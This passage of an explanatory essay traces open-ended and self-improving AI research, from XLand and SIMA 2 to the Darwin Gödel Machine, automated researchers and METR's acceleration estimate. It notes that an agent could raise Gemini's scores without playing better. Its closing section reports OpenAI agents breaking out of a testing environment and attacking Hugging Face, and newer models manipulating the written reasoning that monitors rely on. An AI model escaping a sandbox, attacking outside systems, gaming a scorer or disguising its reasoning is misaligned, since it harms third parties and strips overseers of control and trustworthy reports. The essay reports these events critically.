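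The world's physics, controls and types of object stayed the same throughout these experiments. The agent always received its goal in the same logical notation, and its designers had built the network to evaluate each alternative in an "or" separately, so it is less surprising that an agent would drop one option when an easier one came into view. The agent never had to work out what was worth doing, which is a large part of what Clune hoped an open-ended system would learn.

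In *Did DeepMind just make a big step toward more human-like A.I.?*, published in Fortune, Kahn (2021) called XLand a concrete step towards AGI, "even if only a baby step". Chris Nicholson, the chief executive of Pathmind, told him, "This is the G in AGI." Nicholson's company sold industrial software trained by reinforcement learning, so he knew the methods and stood to gain from better ones. Max Jaderberg, who led the XLand project, told Kahn that researchers should give up the pursuit of top performance in one narrow domain in return for breadth. XLand was progress by that standard, but breadth inside one simulator does not justify Nicholson's remark.

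*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced DeepMind's next XLand agent, AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. Its predecessor had adapted slowly, but AdA could adapt to new tasks about as quickly as people do, even when rewards were rare. During training, DeepMind gave it several tries at each task so that it learned to use what had happened on earlier ones. Its network was a large transformer, the design behind modern language models. AdA was a much better learner than its predecessor, but it wasn't evidence that software could invent better kinds of problem, because its tasks still came from random sampling followed by a filter.

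### Learned algorithms and learned data

AutoML-Zero rediscovered gradient descent, which suggests that a search starting from almost nothing can find a learning algorithm if the algorithm is only about six lines long. Longer programs are much harder to find. If each line could be any of 50 instructions, there would be about 16 billion possible six-line programs and more than 10^20 twelve-line programs. A good search doesn't try them all, but it needs early versions that partly work, and those may not exist for an algorithm that nobody has thought of. Heaven reports that Real believed the method could one day rival human designs, but rediscovering a short, known algorithm was weak evidence for that.

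Generative teaching networks applied the same idea to training data and produced the odd half-digits that Heaven describes. As with POET, the most useful practice was something a human teacher would probably not have set. The network's teaching method was strange, but people had still chosen the goal, which was to recognise real digits.

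## What has happened to the idea since 2021

POET's walkers and the XLand agents started with random weights and learned only from the worlds their makers gave them. Much of the work on the same idea now starts with a large language model, already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and uses it to invent tasks, attempt them, judge the results or rewrite software.

In 2019 Clune suggested giving the environment generator access to the internet. A language model comes close to that because it has been trained on much of the internet's content. By 2023 Clune and colleagues were using one in a project called OMNI to identify tasks that people would find interesting. This gave Clune a practical way to test whether an environment was worthwhile, which he had lacked in 2019. In a successor project, the model wrote the environments as code.

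Starting from a language model also changes what a success would show. If a capable agent emerged from random weights and invented worlds, that would be evidence that search can produce intelligence. An agent built on a language model would be weaker evidence, because it gets a large head start from text that people wrote.

### SIMA 2 and Genie 3

DeepMind's SIMA 2 is the fullest example of the change. The agent plays commercial video games and is built from a version of Gemini, Google's language model, which also handles images and video. It receives the same screen image as a human player and outputs keystrokes and mouse movements. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) lists Clune and Jane Wang as team members, so two of the four people Heaven quoted in May 2021 worked on the agent.

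Without further training, two versions of Gemini succeeded on only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of the tasks that the team could check automatically. The team therefore trained SIMA 2 on a large collection of human play, some of it from pairs of people, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. After this and a round of reinforcement learning, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players in the games it had trained on.

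DeepMind then tried to take people out of the process:

1. One Gemini model looks at the game and sets the agent a task that it can probably manage.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success.
4. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the process repeats.

The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. To compare rounds, they first used a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds it succeeded on all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

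Gemini produced those final scores as well as the scores used in training, which makes the comparison with people hard to trust. The team had adjusted Gemini's scoring to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, but an agent can still learn to get higher scores from Gemini without playing any better.

A second experiment is more convincing. This time Gemini chose the tasks and concentrated on the agent's weak skills, such as using the game's unfamiliar crafting menu. Researchers then gave the agent instructions by hand to see how far it could get through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. Within an hour it had got as far as building a shelter, well beyond what SIMA 2 managed without the extra practice. Generous marking can't explain this, because the game itself controls when a player can build a shelter.

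The last step was to generate the worlds too. Genie 3, another DeepMind model, turns a text description into a scene that a player can move through in real time. SIMA 2 practised tasks in Genie's urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural scenes, which the team had kept out of training. Gemini again did the scoring.

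Heaven reported in his 2021 feature that Clune's hyper-realistic sandbox was years away, and Genie 3 is much closer to it than POET's obstacle courses were. The SIMA Team wrote that Genie had "realized the goal" of a universal world model, which Clune had described in 2019 as one way to produce any type of environment. That claim is too generous, because the agent in the Genie experiment mostly had to find its way to things in realistic scenery, and the team called the experiment preliminary. The team also suggested that such an agent could go on inventing and learning tasks forever, but they tested whether the agent improved, not whether Gemini would eventually run out of new tasks.

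### What Heaven made of it

Heaven covered SIMA 2 on 13 November 2025 in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He had presented XLand as a small step toward general intelligence. The new article was about more general-purpose agents and better robots, a more modest goal that is easier to check. It also quoted two researchers from outside DeepMind, whereas the XLand article had relied on Clune.

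Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, found the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not gone well. "Playing in real time from visual input only is 'hard mode,'" he said. He was open-minded about robots, and thought the real world "both harder and easier than video games". It is harder because a robot can't open a door by pressing a button, and easier because a robot's body has the same abilities everywhere, while a player's abilities change from game to game.

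Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta was more sceptical. He was not surprised that an agent could carry its skills from one game to another, since most games use similar keyboard and mouse controls, and he doubted that it would cope with a game that had unusual controls. He also pointed out that designers make games easy for people to read on a screen, which nobody has done for the view from a robot's camera.

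DeepMind's own results do not resolve either of his objections. SIMA 2 used the same keyboard and mouse in every world, including Genie's. In one unfamiliar game it worked out how to use a suction device, but the screen displayed the words "absorb" and "hold" to prompt the player. Genie's scenes look realistic but are generated images, and the team did not test SIMA 2 on a robot.

### From game worlds to code

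Clune's research has meanwhile moved from training agents in simulated worlds to rewriting the agents' software. He is one of two senior authors on *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which takes part of its name from a theoretical program proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber. That program would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces the proof with a test.

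The system works on coding agents. A coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read, write and run code. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, as are agents with few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own performance on a coding test and proposes a new feature for itself.
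3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent takes the coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes the agents made to themselves included better editing tools and ways of managing long inputs.

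Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed, as the POET team had done. In one version the original agent made all the changes, so later agents' gains in coding ability never helped produce further improvements. Another version kept no archive, and each new agent was built from the latest one. Both did worse than the full system. The second comparison is good evidence for Clune's idea, taken from evolution, that a search should keep mediocre solutions because one of them may later lead to a better one.

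The Darwin Gödel Machine is the closest of the recent systems to an AI that improves itself, but its underlying language model never changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had built in the ordinary way, did all the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues say that agents might one day retrain the model too, but they did not attempt this because of the cost. People also set fixed rules for choosing which agents became parents and which offspring to keep.

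The loop assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that relies less on this assumption because it guides the search by how well whole family lines of agents perform. Both systems still optimize for a score that people chose, although Clune had earlier argued against distant targets. But a coding agent that solves a fifth of the problems at the start is close enough to the goal for its score to be informative.

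Clune also worked on the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that generates research ideas, runs the experiments and writes up the results. The team submitted three papers written by the second version to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, whose reviewers did not know which papers were AI-written. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

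Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain why such results are weak evidence. When a major conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also generate many papers at little expense, submit them, and announce only the successes. Sakana's result is stronger evidence than a selectively reported success because we know about the two papers that fell short, but one success in three at a workshop is still little evidence of how reliably the system does good research.

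In January 2026 Clune co-founded the company Recursive, which announced $650 million in funding in May. The name refers to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI improves AI and the improved AI carries out the next round. In 2019 Clune had complained that AI-GAs received very little money, a complaint that would be hard to make now. However, the funding reflects investors' hopes and is not evidence that the loop will work.

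### An automated researcher

The large companies are pursuing a different version of AI that makes AI. In March 2026 Heaven interviewed Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, about the company's plan to build an automated researcher. The previous autumn, OpenAI had set a target of September 2026 for a system that could do the work of a research intern and March 2028 for a full automated researcher.

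This is automated research, and it need not involve open-ended search. POET had no final course and chose its own next problem, whereas OpenAI's staff give its agents problems to work on, with the aim of producing a better model. The word "open-ended" adds to the confusion because Kirgis and colleagues use it for any research question that no automatic score can settle, so even a project that finishes in a week can be open-ended in their sense.

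In Heaven's article, Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI cautioned that the more tasks a system has to carry out in a row, the lower its chance of getting them all right. An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time on each step would complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that one error ruins the project, but an agent that notices its mistakes can do much better.

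Six months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first target. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, which can be hours even when they produce nothing useful.

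Some of OpenAI's other data support Downey. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI acknowledged that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures.

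Kirgis and colleagues had tested agents on whole research projects that summer. They took the research questions from two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles what a model was trained on. For each question, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale of 1 to 6, the agent's papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

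The agents failed mainly because of poor judgement, not chained errors. They started with ambitious ideas, dropped them after small and unconvincing tests, and spent most of the remaining time defending a weak result. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking it. They did, however, review the literature, repair crashing machines and run hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Of the eleven colleagues who gave a prediction before the test, nine had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

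The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. But each agent also had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance either, though it might have rejected any paper. A second test on one of the questions, with an OpenAI model and OpenAI's own software, produced nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the work with some of them.

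Open-ended search is supposed to prevent a system from settling too early on a poor direction. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its unpromising agents in case they turn out to be useful, and a research agent could keep its abandoned ideas too. But the Darwin Gödel Machine also needs a score to decide where to look next, and nobody has a reliable way to score research ideas.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

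An agent that cannot write a good paper may still be very useful to a company. The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees at Anthropic to examine whether AI was accelerating research there. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

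The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even so, METR had far more access than any other outsider whose findings appear here, and Anthropic did not control its main conclusions.

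METR's result is compatible with the two rejected papers, because it concerns tasks with clear answers and the agents in the other study were good at engineering. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is raising well-defined scores and how much needs original research. If most of it is raising scores, agents with poor judgement could still double the pace.

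Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR had found no clear bottleneck and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could still hit a bottleneck. Judgement is a plausible bottleneck, since OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested were much worse at judgement than at engineering.

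Little of this acceleration supports the case for AI-GAs in particular. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, while AI does much of the work. This is closer to Clune's manual path than to an algorithm left to run until general intelligence emerges. Clune expected the manual path to be slow partly because people would have to find and combine so many components, but agents that write code and run experiments weaken that objection.

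### Pachocki on the risks

Pachocki also accepted in his interview with Heaven that a system able to run a whole research programme raised serious unanswered questions. He favoured keeping very powerful models in sandboxes, closed environments where they could do no damage, and using other models to monitor the reasoning that the powerful models write down as they work.

Both safeguards looked weaker by September. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had paused part of its training in response. In an essay, "An Alien Mind", which Kahn reported on, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". Newer models could manipulate their written reasoning, and could sometimes complete complex tasks without any. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and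 said no company had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Yet Pachocki also argued that the need to build defences was the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Kahn called this circular. The argument is not strictly circular, because a company could need better defences against models its rivals will build anyway. But every company can give the same reason, and if they all act on it, none of them will slow down.
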